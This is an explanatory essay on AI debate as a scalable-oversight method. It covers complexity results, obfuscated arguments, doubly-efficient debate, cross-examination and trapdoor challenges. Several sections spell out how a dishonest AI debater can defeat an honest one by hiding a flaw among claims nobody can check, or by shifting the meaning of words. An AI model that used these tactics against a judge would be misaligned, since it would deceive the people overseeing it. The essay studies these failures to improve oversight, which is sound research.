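Li and colleagues give a short proof, which they describe as folklore, that finding the invalid line in a resolution refutation is at least as hard as any problem in PLS. They reduce from a puzzle already known to be that hard. The puzzle has nodes numbered from 0 upwards, each with an arrow to some node, possibly itself. The top node's arrow goes to a lower node. An answer is a node whose arrow goes to a higher node, or one whose arrow goes to a lower node that points to itself. Following the arrows from the top always leads to an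 answer, because the node numbers can't decrease forever.

The reduction turns each node into one line of a refutation. The formula can be the one from before, with the conditions "*x* or *y*" and "not *x* or *y*", which setting both variables to true satisfies:

- If the node is a dead end, its line is "*y*", resolved from the two conditions. This is valid, and no valid line uses it.
- If the node is an answer to the puzzle, its line is the empty clause, with the justification that it is a weakening of "*x* or *y*". This is invalid, because weakening can't remove options.
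- Otherwise, its line is the empty clause, as a weakening of the line that its arrow goes to. That line is also the empty clause, so this is valid (the weakening adds nothing).

Here is a puzzle with eight nodes and the refutation it produces:

| Node | Arrow goes to | Line | Justification | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | empty clause | weakening of line 4 | yes |
| 6 | 3 | empty clause | weakening of "*x* or *y*" | no |
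| 5 | 5 | *y* | resolution of the two conditions | yes |
| 4 | 2 | empty clause | weakening of line 2 | yes |
| 3 | 3 | *y* | resolution of the two conditions | yes |
| 2 | 1 | empty clause | weakening of "*x* or *y*" | no |
| 1 | 1 | *y* | resolution of the two conditions | yes |
| 0 | 0 | *y* | resolution of the two conditions | yes |

Line 7 comes last, so this is a supposed refutation of a satisfiable formula. Its invalid lines are 2 and 6, which are exactly the answers to the puzzle. The path from the top (7, 4, 2) ends at node 2 and does not pass through node 6.

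The answers are obvious with eight nodes, but the construction also works when a circuit describes the arrows of 2<sup>100</sup> nodes. Producing any line takes only two lookups, one to follow the node's arrow and one to follow the next arrow. A fast method for finding invalid lines in succinct refutations would therefore solve the puzzle, and with it every problem in PLS.

The search is hard because the searcher doesn't know which lines depend on which others. The formula adds no difficulty, since it has only two conditions and it is obvious how to satisfy them. This hardness result is also worst-case, so if PLS is hard, it shows that errors are hard to find in some succinct refutations, but not that they are hard to find in a typical one.

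### Walking down through false lines

The same problem is also no harder than PLS, because the satisfying values give a way to search for the flaw. Given values for *x* and *y*, one can easily check whether a clause is true. Resolution never derives a false conclusion from true premises, so if a line is false but validly derived, at least one of its premises is also false.

The search starts at the empty clause, which is always false, and repeatedly moves to a false premise of the current line. Premises always have lower line numbers, so the search must end. It ends either at a false line whose premises are all true, which is an invalid step, or at a condition of the formula that the values don't meet, which shows that the evidence was wrong. In the eight-line refutation, the search goes from line 7 to line 4 to line 2. Line 2 is false but its premise, "*x* or *y*", is true, so line 2 is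 invalid.

The walk is easy to follow but may be very long. In a refutation with 2<sup>100</sup> lines, it could pass through a large share of them. Testing a line halfway down doesn't let us jump ahead, because nobody knows whether that line is on the path. In the table, line 3 is true and line 4 is false, but line 4 depends on line 2, not on line 3, so the change from true to false between these neighbours doesn't show where the argument goes wrong.

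The walk to a flaw is short when the argument tree has few levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues split the record of a computation in half at each level, so a million steps give a tree of about twenty levels. A debater who could tell whether each claim in that tree is true would reach a flaw in about twenty moves. Casting out nines gave a similar shortcut for the multiplication, because it tested each row as well as the final answer.

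The walk can also follow a quantity other than truth. For a resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle that is too short, there are no satisfying values to test the lines with. Li and colleagues first assign about a tenth of the pigeons to holes at random. For at least half of the possible assignments, this leaves only fairly short clauses. They then use a score that is at most 1 for the formula's conditions and equals the number of pigeons for the empty clause. The score of a validly derived line is at most the sum of its premises' scores, so a valid proof must have a line with a middling score somewhere between the conditions and the empty clause. But clauses with middling scores have to be long, and no long ones remain, so the walk reaches an invalid step instead. The problem is slightly harder than PLS because of the random assignment, and it is complete for a class that they describe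 as a randomized version of PLS.

### Short trees with claims nobody can evaluate

To walk down the tree, the searcher has to judge whether claims are true, not just check steps. In the factoring example, every step is quick to check, but nobody can tell whether a large interval contains a factor. The walk would take only a few hundred moves, but the searcher has no way to choose them.

The exhaustive argument about a formula *F* has the same problem. Someone who could tell, for any *i*, whether the claim "none of the first *i* choices satisfies *F*" is true could find the first satisfying choice in about *n* tests by halving the range each time. It is easy to check that this claim follows from the one before, but deciding whether it is true is as hard as deciding whether *F* has a solution among those choices. Lines with "for every" in Wrong Proof can likewise be easy to check as steps but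 hard to evaluate as true or false.

A debate has to finish in a reasonable number of rounds, so designers use trees with few levels to avoid long walks. But for some arguments, this replaces a long walk with claims that nobody can evaluate. In the puzzle with 2<sup>100</sup> nodes, suppose a debater claims that following the arrows from the top for 2<sup>99</sup> moves leads to a particular node. The debater can name the node halfway along and split this into two claims about 2<sup>98</sup> moves each. After 99 such splits, the judge has to check only one arrow. But if the original claim is false, the opponent has to say at every level which half is false. The only known general way to find out is to follow the arrows, which takes 2<sup>98</sup> moves at the first split alone.

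## Why can an honest debater who is sure of the answer still lose?

An honest debater who knows the right answer can still lose because it also has to name a false subclaim in every round. Its opponent chooses the subclaims, and the honest debater may have reached its answer through reasoning that doesn't involve them.

### What the PSPACE result assumes

The theorem that debate can decide every problem in PSPACE seems to rule this difficulty out, because the honest side always wins. Its proof uses the standard fact that any yes-or-no question in PSPACE can be turned into a game of polynomial length, in which two players take turns and a fast procedure then determines the winner. The answer is "yes" exactly when the first player can force a win. In the debate, the debaters' statements are the moves, and the judge runs the procedure.

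If the answer is "no", then whatever the dishonest debater says first, the honest debater has a reply that keeps a winning position, and the same holds for every later statement. The theorem assumes optimal play, so the honest debater makes such a reply every time. Irving and colleagues justify this by allowing the debaters "arbitrary computational power". With a hundred one-bit statements there are about 10<sup>30</sup> possible debates, and an unlimited debater can work backwards through all of them to see which replies win.

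A polynomial-time debater almost certainly can't find winning replies for every question. If one could, we could let it play both sides and read the answer off the judge's verdict. Every problem in PSPACE would then have a polynomial-time solution, which hardly any complexity theorist believes. A limited debater may still know the answers to many hard questions, through a shortcut or a reliable source, but knowing an answer doesn't give it the replies it needs to defend that answer.

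### The chance of guessing right

Suppose every false claim in the dishonest debater's tree rests on *q* subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and the tree has *d* levels. An honest debater with no idea where the false one is picks it with probability 1/*q* at each level. A single wrong choice loses the debate, so its chance of reaching the false leaf is

(1/*q*) × (1/*q*) × ... × (1/*q*) = *q*<sup>−*d*</sup>.

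For *q* = 10 and *d* = 6, that is one in a million. The tree has a million leaves, so this is also the chance that someone who picks a leaf at random hits the false one. The honest debater's certainty that the conclusion is false hasn't improved its odds at all. (The odds are much better if many subclaims at each level are false.)

Partial knowledge helps less than one might expect, because the errors compound. If the debater picks the false subclaim with the same probability at every level, independently of its other choices, its chances of winning are:

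| Chance of a right choice at each level | Wins with 6 levels | Wins with 20 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in a million | 1 in 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 50% | 1.6% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 53% | 12% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% |

A debater that correctly identifies the false subclaim nine times out of ten still loses about seven out of eight debates with twenty levels.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, list the assumptions that debate relies on, including that the two AI systems have equal abilities and that one of them is truthful. The honest debater can lose even when both assumptions hold, because both debaters may be ignorant of where the false leaf is, but only the honest one needs to know. In the tree with a million leaves, the dishonest debater writes ten subclaims a round, or sixty in all, while the honest debater might have to check every leaf. Lying is then easier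 than refuting the lie, which is the reverse of the hope behind the 2018 proposal. Training on wins and losses would teach a system to make such arguments, since defending the truth against them almost never wins.

### When the whole computation is on the page

The gap closes if the dishonest debater has to write out its entire argument and the honest debater can redo the work. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* turns this into a protocol for questions that a known computation of *T* steps answers, some of which may be human judgments:

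1. One debater writes out every step of the computation, ending with its answer.
2. The other debater names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone, asking a human at most one question. If the step is wrong, the objector wins, and otherwise the writer does.

The honest objector runs the computation itself and compares the two records line by line. Suppose the rule is to start from 1 and repeatedly double the number and add 1, and the dishonest debater claims that the sixth number is 59:

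| Line | Honest debater's record | Dishonest debater's record | Does the dishonest line follow from the one above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | starting value |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | yes |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | yes |
| 4 | 15 | 14 | no |
| 5 | 31 | 29 | yes |
| 6 | 63 | 59 | yes |

Three lines differ from the true record, but only line 4 contains a flaw. An honest debater that objected to line 6, where the false answer appears, would lose, because 59 is twice 29 plus 1. It should object to the first line where the records differ. All earlier lines match the true computation, so that line depends only on correct values and the error must be in the line itself.

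If the final answer is false, the records must differ somewhere, however much computing power the dishonest debater has. The honest debater needs about *T* log *T* steps, only slightly more than the *T* steps needed to answer the question without a debate. The judge asks at most one question about human judgment, no matter how large *T* is. The protocol is called "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with little work.

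A variant for computations that use little memory avoids showing the judge a long record. The writer states what the memory contains halfway through, the objector says which half is wrong, and they repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains. These are the same moves as in the game about following 2<sup>99</sup> arrows, where the honest debater was helpless, but here a limited debater can rerun *T* steps, so it knows what the memory should contain at every halfway point.

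The comparison requires definite answers, but people often disagree about matters of judgment. For these cases, the writer in the paper's method states a probability at each step. For example, an AI system reviewing the research on caffeine and learning estimates that three quarters of human raters would say a certain study has a clear methodological flaw. If the opponent's estimate is very different, it objects, and the judge asks a sample of people. The size of the sample doesn't grow with *T*, as long as small errors in the estimates barely change the final answer.

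In both versions, the honest debater wins because it can work out the right entry for every line. It can then check any subclaim the opponent makes against its own record.

### The price of writing everything out

These guarantees cover only computations that a person could have checked by reading the whole record, given enough time. The debaters have to produce that record or redo it, so the argument can't be longer than they can write.

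A reader of Barnes and Christiano's post on obfuscated arguments suggested a similar rule. Each debater would first write out a detailed argument in language the judge understands, and the opponent could then quote any unsupported passage. The reply in the comments was that this works only for questions where the debaters can write the whole argument down.

An AI system may reach an answer by a far shorter route than the one people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a system that has learned fast heuristics from an enormous training dataset, where a justification people could follow might be as long as the dataset. The post also considers the objection that some computations may not break down into steps humans can judge at all. It replies that human judgment is itself a computation, and that one kind of computer can generally simulate another with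 at most a polynomial slowdown. But a polynomial slowdown can still be huge, since one of *n*<sup>100</sup> would turn ten steps into 10<sup>100</sup>.

### Questions that neither side can answer

Brown-Cohen and Irving's post extends the model to cover this case, using two oracles. The human oracle answers a question with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The debater oracle represents what the AI systems can tell directly, from training or instinct. It can answer every question that the human oracle can, and some others. Each of its answers has a longer justification made of steps that people can judge.

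Suppose the AI's computation takes *t* steps, each of which may ask the debater oracle a question, and that justifying one answer to people also takes *t* steps. The full human-readable argument has *t*<sup>2</sup> steps. For *t* = 1,000, that is a million steps, and the debaters would like to avoid writing them. The recursive protocol expands only the part under dispute:

1. The first debater writes out the short computation, including the debater oracle's supposed answers.
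2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The first debater writes out the human-readable justification for that step only.
4. The opponent names one step of the justification.
5. The judge checks that step with at most one question to a human.

Each round takes *t* steps, so the whole debate takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. The saving grows if the AI's short computation relies on shortcuts that themselves rely on shortcuts. With four levels, the debaters write 4,000 steps instead of a trillion.

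When the debater oracle can answer all the questions, this works just as well as the earlier protocol. The honest debater compares the thousand answers with its own, names the first one that differs, and repeats the comparison on the justification.

The dishonest debater can break the protocol by asking questions that the debater oracle can't answer. The protocol also covers problems in which the first debater proposes the plan for reaching the answer, so a dishonest first debater can choose a plan full of such questions. The truthful answer to each is "I don't know", but the dishonest debater confidently answers "yes" or "no". In the worst case, exactly one of a thousand answers is wrong, and that one makes the conclusion false. The honest debater may know from a quick test that the conclusion is false, but it can only answer "I don't know" to each question. The human oracle can't answer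 these questions either, so the judge can't reject an answer by checking it directly.

To find the wrong answer, the honest debater would have to carry out the long computation behind each question. If there are a thousand questions and each takes a thousand steps, that is a million steps, which recursion was supposed to avoid. The dishonest debater has to justify only the one answer its opponent picks, and that answer is probably true. The list of intervals in the factoring example is an argument of this form.

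In the one-oracle model, the debaters can predict what a human would say about every step, so they can recognize any false line. The two-oracle model is more realistic because its "I don't know" option allows a debater to know a conclusion without knowing whether every intermediate claim an opponent might assert is true.

### The limit at MA

Barnes and Christiano had previously extended the PSPACE result to a larger class, NEXP. Roughly, a debate could settle any question whose answer has a step-by-step argument, even an exponentially long one. Like the original theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. They concluded that if the debaters run in polynomial time, judges can essentially trust only conclusions in the class MA.

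MA stands for Merlin–Arthur, after a wizard who supplies proofs and a king who checks them. A yes-or-no problem is in MA if it has a polynomial-time checker, which may make random choices, that meets two conditions. When the answer is "yes", some proof of polynomial length convinces the checker with probability above 2/3. When the answer is "no", every proof convinces it with probability below 1/3. Without the random choices, MA would be the same as NP, and many complexity theorists suspect the two are equal anyway.

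Barnes and Christiano's reasoning is that an unrefuted argument deserves trust only if the opponent could be expected to find a flaw in it, and a polynomial-time opponent can inspect only a polynomial number of steps. If it has no insight into where a flaw might be, there are two ways it can still be relied on to find one:

- The argument is short enough to check completely.
- The argument would need so many flaws to reach a false conclusion that random checks would probably hit one.

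In both cases, a debater supplies an object of polynomial length, and a polynomial-time procedure, which may make random choices, checks it. (For a huge argument that random checks can settle, the object is the short rule that generates the argument.) Problems that can be settled this way are in the complexity class MA. Barnes and Christiano present the limit as an analogy and don't prove it formally. The limit also applies to arguments in general, so debaters might do better on some restricted class of arguments in which they can reliably find flaws.

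The factoring example falls within this limit because the judge can check the whole proof that the number is composite. An honest debater is at serious risk of losing when it has neither a complete argument that the judge could follow nor a way to find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

Barnes and Christiano write that experts are justified in being 90% confident about far more questions than they could settle with an explicit argument that a layperson can check. Experts' concepts keep their reasoning short, and experts may trust those concepts from long experience without being able to derive them from simpler principles. Explaining these concepts to a layperson takes a long argument whose structure may have little to do with how the expert thinks. An opponent can then write a false argument with a similar structure, and the expert's instincts may not help find the flaw in it.

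If the debaters could check every step, a debate would not be strictly necessary. As Barnes and Christiano point out, both sides could write out their whole arguments, and an AI model trained to imitate human judgment could look for errors. Doubly-efficient debate makes it possible to rely on actual people instead, because the opponent checks the argument and a human looks only at the step the opponent names.

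Work on proofs with a single AI system suggests how much the judge loses when the opponent can't find the flaw. Chen and colleagues cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such system can efficiently convince a judge of the result of every computation that involves an oracle, such as human judgment. The obstacle is computations whose result can change if a single oracle answer is wrong. For example, one wrong vote changes whether the number of "yes" votes in a survey is odd or even, so a judge working with one untrusted system would have to check every vote. With a second system, the judge doesn't have to, provided that system can point to the wrong vote. If it knows only that the result is wrong, the judge still has to check them all.

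### Reading is cheap, searching isn't

Human judges have limited time, so it matters how much of a debate they have to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits that a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to always reach the right answer.

Their main protocol treats the computation as a circuit of *s* logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that gate's number, which takes log<sub>2</sub> *s* bits, and then three more bits for the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For a million gates, the total is about 23 bits.

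The judge can't do much better. Each bit read determines which of two bits to read next, so a judge who reads *k* bits can reach fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> different positions across all possible debates. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge must read about 20 bits. Letting the judge make random choices saves at most about three bits.

The paper then applies the protocol to the judge's own work. In any debate with a polynomial-time judge, one debater writes out the judge's computation gate by gate, and the other points to an error in it. The judge therefore needs to read only a number of bits proportional to log *n* for every problem in PSPACE, where *n* is the length of the question. According to the paper, about 20 bits are enough for a million-bit question, however complex the problem. But that is the lower bound for questions of this length, and the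 protocol may need somewhat more. If checking the original debate took a circuit with 10<sup>12</sup> gates, for example, the judge would read about 43 bits, which is still very few.

These results assume all-powerful debaters. For a circuit of a million gates this hardly matters, because the honest debater can evaluate every gate and name the first one that differs, as in doubly-efficient debate. But the result for PSPACE also requires perfect play in the original debate, before anyone writes down the gates, which limited debaters can't provide. The definition counts only what the judge reads, not the debater's work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the effect of limits on the debaters' computing power as an open problem.

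For limited debaters, then, the bottleneck is finding the flaw. In the tree with ten subclaims at each of six levels, the honest debater needs 20 bits to name the flawed leaf, because there are a million leaves and 2<sup>20</sup> is slightly more than a million. A judge can read 20 bits in a few seconds, but without any clue to where the flaw is, the debater has to check half a million leaves on average to find the flawed one.

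## Must the dishonest debater know where its own flaw lies?

A dishonest debater doesn't have to know which of its steps is wrong. Because its conclusion is false, at least one supporting step must be wrong, but the debater can pick subclaims whose truth it can't predict. The dishonest debater in the factoring example did this when it split the range of possible factors without knowing where the actual factors were. Barnes and Christiano also give a general method for doing this that doesn't depend on cryptography.

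### Leaving the flaw to chance

Suppose a seller claims that a used car has never been in a crash. The buyer has an insurance record showing that it has, but neither of them has inspected the car. A seller who followed the recipe would do the following:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. For example, the seller says that every panel still has its factory paint.
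2. Check that the subclaim would support the answer if everyone accepted it, and that an honest debater might plausibly say the same thing.
3. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. The seller says that this car has its factory paint, so it can't have been in a crash.
4. If the opponent disputes either part, defend that part in the same way.

If a garage has repainted a panel, the claim about the paint is false. Otherwise the claim is true but doesn't show that there was no crash. The buyer knows that one part of the argument must be wrong, but neither the buyer nor the seller knows which, so the buyer has to guess which part to dispute.

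If the buyer guesses wrong, the seller defends a true claim. If the buyer guesses right and disputes the paint, the seller has a new false claim to defend and uses the same method again, perhaps by arguing that the car was never repainted because its service history mentions no repainting. Barnes and Christiano write that after many rounds, the debater is either defending a true claim or has collected many false claims it is allowed to assume, which make a false answer easy to defend.

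The factoring argument follows the same recipe. If a number is prime, it certainly has no factor below *X*. If it is composite, *X* can be chosen so that this claim is about 50% likely to be true.

A mechanic could beat the seller without seeing the car, because crashed cars often keep their factory paint. The recipe therefore works only against opponents who know the conclusion is false but can't judge the individual steps. The hard part is finding subclaims that sound relevant but that such an opponent can't judge. Barnes and Christiano thought this was possible for all the physics questions in their debates between people.

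### One false leaf in four

Barnes and Christiano also give an example in formal logic where the error is provably equally likely to be anywhere. "*P* ⇒ *Q*" (*P* implies *Q*) is false only when *P* is true and *Q* is false.

Suppose the debater has to defend a false claim *F*. It picks some statement *A* that is 50% likely to be true, and claims both *A* and *A* ⇒ *F*. Since *F* is false, *A* ⇒ *F* is true exactly when *A* is false. So exactly one of the two claims is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

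Barnes and Christiano continue the argument by defending *A* with two claims, *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*, where *B* is a new statement. Together these imply *A*, and both are true whenever *A* is true. If *A* is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether *B* is true. The more obvious defense, *B* and *B* ⇒ *A*, would add an unnecessary error when *A* is true and *B* is false, because it would support a true claim with a false one.

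The debater defends *A* ⇒ *F* in the same way, using another statement *C*. The argument then has four leaves:

- **1.1:** *B* ⇒ *A*
- **1.2:** (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*
- **2.1:** *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)
- **2.2:** (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)

If *A* is false, then *A* ⇒ *F* is true, so leaves 2.1 and 2.2 are both true. If *A* is true, leaves 1.1 and 1.2 are both true. The remaining possibilities are:

| *A* | Other statement that matters | The only false leaf | Probability |
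|---|---|---|---|
| false | *B* is true | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| false | *B* is false | 1.2 | 1/4 |
| true | *C* is true | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| true | *C* is false | 2.2 | 1/4 |

The probabilities are based on the assumption that knowing whether *A* is true gives no information about *B* or *C*. Every split is logically valid, so the judge can't object to the argument's structure. The only flaw is in one of the four leaves.

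Splitting can continue to any depth. Each split turns a true claim into two true claims, and a false claim into one true claim and one false claim. After *k* levels, a false claim has been split into 2<sup>*k*</sup> leaves. Exactly one leaf is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. With twenty levels, there are 1,048,576 leaves.

The full tree contains a new statement for every split, over a million in all. But a debate follows one path, so the debater needs to pick only twenty statements.

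An opponent who knew whether *A*, *B* and *C* were true could find the false leaf immediately. The debater therefore needs statements that nobody can settle, such as "the 10<sup>30</sup>th decimal digit of π is even". But then the second claim would be something like "if that digit is even, RSA-2048 is prime". This is fine in logic, where the two halves of an implication can be unrelated, but any human judge would reject it at once. Hiding the flaw is easy if relevance doesn't matter, so in practice the difficulty lies in the recipe's other requirements, that the subclaim should support the answer and sound honest.

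### Who can find the flaw

A dishonest debater might write exactly the same argument whether or not it knows where the flaw is. There are four possibilities:

| Who can find the flaw | Example | What the dishonest debater did |
|---|---|---|
| Neither debater | It divided up the possible factors of RSA-2048, which it can't factor. | It asserted claims without knowing whether they were true. |
| Only the dishonest debater | It multiplied two large primes itself and argues that the product is prime. | It lied about a particular step. |
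| Both debaters | It claims that there are 26 primes below 100, and both debaters can count them. | It lied about a particular step and hoped to get away with it. |
| Only the honest debater | It wrote 4 × 8 + 5 = 38 by accident, and its opponent noticed. | It made a mistake. |

When both debaters know where the flaw is, the game works as intended. Barnes and Christiano's rules make use of this knowledge by letting debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which disputed claim the debate turns to next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can do this several times, because it will win the points back when the judge sees the false step. A dishonest debater attacking a sound argument also has to give up points, but never finds a flaw. If neither debater knows where the flaw is, the honest debater has to give up points to follow a guess.

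A flaw that only the dishonest side can find is an ordinary case of deception. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the example of Robert Moses, an unelected New York official. According to Robert Caro's biography, Moses drafted laws with a few carefully chosen phrases that gave him great power, and legislators passed them without realizing it. The suggested remedy is an equally skilled lawyer on the other side, who could find the phrases so that both sides would know where they were.

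Two AI debaters can be better matched than two lawyers. Barnes explained to Filan, the host of the AXRP podcast, that the debaters would be copies of the same model and would share activations, the numbers a model computes while it works. The honest copy should then know what the dishonest copy is planning. If this worked perfectly, neither debater could keep a secret from the other, so each could find any flaw the other could find. Sharing activations would not help with a flaw that neither can find.

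This also affects what it means to call the debater dishonest. In the tree with twenty levels, the chance that any given leaf is false is less than one in a million, so the debater can sincerely believe each leaf it shows the judge. None of those leaves is then a lie, meaning a statement the speaker believes to be false. The claims near the top are more like bluffs, because the debater asserts them confidently while thinking they are about 50% likely. Only the conclusion is a lie, and only if the debater knows it is false. The recipe doesn't require the debater to know this, since it starts from an answer that "may or may not be true".

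A method that read an AI system's beliefs from its activations might reveal that the system doesn't believe its conclusion, which would be very useful. But it couldn't reveal where the flaw is, because the system has no belief about that. A judge who can't see the system's beliefs could ask whether the argument is the debater's actual reason for its answer. But honest experts may fail this test too, because the argument they give a layperson can differ from their own reasoning.

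### Questioning an earlier copy

Some dishonest arguments have no fixed flaw, because the debater changes what the words mean. This came up when people debated problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as what happens to the water level when a floating block of ice containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, and the air weighs almost nothing. Barnes told Filan that one debater used "the iceberg" sometimes for the ice alone and sometimes for the ice and the bubble together.

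Suppose there are 10 litres of ice, weighing 9.2 kilograms, around a 2-litre bubble. A dishonest debater who wants to show that the level falls makes two claims:

1. The iceberg pushes aside 92% of its own volume of water.
2. If it does, it pushes aside more than the 9.2 litres of water it melts into, so the level falls.

| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ice alone (10 litres) | True: 92% of 10 litres is 9.2 litres. | False: 9.2 litres isn't more than 9.2 litres. |
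| Ice and bubble (12 litres) | False: it pushes aside 9.2 litres, not 11. | True: 92% of 12 litres is about 11 litres. |

The dishonest debater can defend whichever claim the honest debater disputes by choosing the meaning that makes it true. The judge sees only that claim, so they may not notice the change in meaning.

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by adding a rule called cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of that debater. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant and quote the reply to the judge. The copy doesn't know which claim the opponent has disputed, so it can't tell which meaning would be convenient.

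In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the bubble. If the copy consistently says yes, the honest debater disputes claim 1. If it consistently says no, the honest debater disputes claim 2. If the copy answers at random, the honest debater can ask again and show the judge two contradictory answers. The rules in *Writeup* allow about ten attempts at each question, and a copy choosing at random between two answers would have only a 1 in 512 chance of giving the same answer all ten times.

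Nobody can save a copy of a person, so in the experiments with people a teammate stood in for the copy. The teammate saw the debate only up to the statement in question and then had to explain what that statement meant, which gave debaters a reason to leave clear notes about their intentions.

Cross-examination is also how Barnes and Christiano extended the theoretical result for debate from PSPACE to NEXP. A debater who answers questions in order can adapt each answer to the debate so far, but a saved copy can't. To avoid contradictions, the copy needs a fixed answer to every possible question, which is as demanding as writing out the whole argument in advance, even if the argument is exponentially long.

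*Writeup* argues that a dishonest debater must now either contradict itself or commit to every detail ahead of time, in which case the honest debater can focus on the flaw. This works for the iceberg because the honest debater understands the physics and can see which claim fails once the meaning is fixed. It doesn't work for the factoring argument. "No number in this interval divides RSA-2048" has only one meaning, and a copy that answers "no factor" for every interval never contradicts itself, even though its answers can't all be true. The argument was already complete and its flaw was already in a fixed place, so questioning the copy tells the honest debater nothing new about where the flaw is. *Writeup* recognizes this and lists arguments too big for either debater to understand as the next problem to work on.

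Even if the dishonest debater multiplied the primes itself and knows where the flaw is, its copy can tell the same lie about that interval every time, which leaves no contradiction for cross-examination to expose.

### Asking a question with a planted answer

A debater that can't factor RSA-2048 has no hidden knowledge of its factors. But to defend its argument, it has to claim that it can tell, for every interval, whether the interval contains a factor, which it can't do. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing this ability on a different number.

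The honest debater secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and gives only the product to a fresh copy of its opponent, which hasn't seen the debate. It then asks whether the product has a factor in a certain interval. With small numbers, it might multiply 89 by 101 to get 8,989 and ask whether 8,989 has a factor between 79 and 89. If the copy says no, the honest debater names 89, and the judge needs only one division to see that the copy was wrong. The honest debater can't find the flaw in the original argument, but it knows where the flaw in this new one is because it chose the primes.

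The authors call the planted answer a trapdoor. The modified rules are as follows:

1. The first debater writes out its computation, including answers to questions that people can't judge directly.
2. The opponent either names a step that it says is wrong, as before, or makes up a related question to which it holds a secret answer.
3. If it makes up a question, a fresh copy of the first debater answers it. If the copy gives a definite answer, the opponent can continue the debate on that question.
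4. If the copy says that it doesn't know, the opponent has to go back and name a step in the original argument.

The proposal has two requirements. The opponent must be able to generate questions together with their answers, even when nobody could work out the answers from the questions alone. The first debater must also be unable to distinguish the planted questions from the ones that come up in real debates. For example, if the debate is about RSA-2048 and the planted number is noticeably shorter, the copy can recognize that the question is planted and say that it doesn't know.

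#### When nobody can plant an answer

Factoring meets the first condition because anyone can multiply. The post gives a problem that doesn't, based on a cryptographic hash function. This is a function that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody knows a better way to get a particular output than trying inputs one after another. The problem is: given a string *x*, find a string *w* such that hashing the two together gives a fixed output, such as all zeros. (Bitcoin miners solve an easier version, in which only the start of the output has to be zeros.)

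Checking a proposed *w* takes one calculation. But to plant an answer, the challenger would have to find an *x* and a *w* that together hash to zeros. With a good hash function, finding even one such pair is infeasible, so the challenger can't produce an answer any more than the debater can.

A small change makes planting easy. Suppose the problem gives two random strings, *x* and *y*, and asks for a *w* such that hashing *x* with *w* gives *y*. The challenger can instead pick *x* and *w* at random and hash them once to get *y*. This *y* isn't random, since it depends on *x* and *w*, but nobody without *w* can feasibly tell the difference.

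| | Fixed output | Chosen output |
|---|---|---|
| Given | *x* | *x* and *y* |
| Find *w* so that | the hash of *x* and *w* is all zeros | the hash of *x* and *w* is *y* |
| Planting an answer | infeasible | takes one calculation |

The authors suggest that planting depends on being free to choose the output after choosing the answer. With logical formulas, one can choose values for the variables, then decide where to write "not" so that these values meet every condition. Similarly, to plant a large group of people in a network who all know each other, one can choose the group, then connect any members who don't already know each other.

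The hash problem shows that some hard questions have no trapdoor, but the post doesn't turn it into an obfuscated argument. One could do so by making *w* ten binary digits longer than the output. There would then be 1,024 times as many candidates for *w* as possible outputs, so if the function behaves randomly, about a thousand candidates would give all zeros. A dishonest debater could claim that none do, then divide the candidates into intervals and claim the same of each. The honest debater would be almost certain that the overall claim is false, but neither side could find an interval where it fails, and no one could plant a test question. This example is contrived, and the post asks readers for a problem that splits naturally into hard parts without trapdoors.

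#### Making planting possible by assumption

One could try to guarantee that planting is possible by restricting the questions that come up in debates. The post considers requiring that, for every check that appears in the questions, the opposite check appears nearly as often. A challenger could then pick an input and a proposed answer at random and run the check. The challenger would ask the original question if the answer passed and the opposite question if it failed, and would have a correct answer either way.

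Reversing a question can make it much harder. A computer can quickly decide whether a network has a route of *at most* a certain length between two points, but deciding whether it has a *longer* one that visits no point twice is NP-hard. An honest debater who could answer every question of the first kind would also have to answer questions of the second kind, and would fail on many of them.

This helps explain why the rules let the copy say "I don't know". A dishonest debater can also issue challenges, and without this option it could beat an honest opponent by planting answers to unfairly hard questions.

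#### The copy can decline to answer

A reader objected that the dishonest debater's copy could use the same option. The copy can tell that it doesn't know the secret factors, so it can say "I don't know", even though the debater claims in the main debate to have checked every interval. The challenger then has to go back to the original argument, where it can only guess.

The reply in the comments was that one would need an argument linking the difficulty of the two problems. If they were equally hard, a debater that kept answering "I don't know" to the planted questions would probably be bluffing about the original one, and the judge could count those answers as evidence. For example, if a debater that could factor such numbers succeeded nine times out of ten, it would have a one in 100,000 chance of failing five times in a row. But this calculation holds only if the planted numbers are no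 harder to factor than RSA-2048, and the judge has to trust the challenger on that.

The reply conceded that the team didn't know how to state the similarity between problems both precisely and plausibly, so the protocol didn't work as it stood. It mentioned a different protocol with better properties, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025.

### Using a program to find its own mistakes

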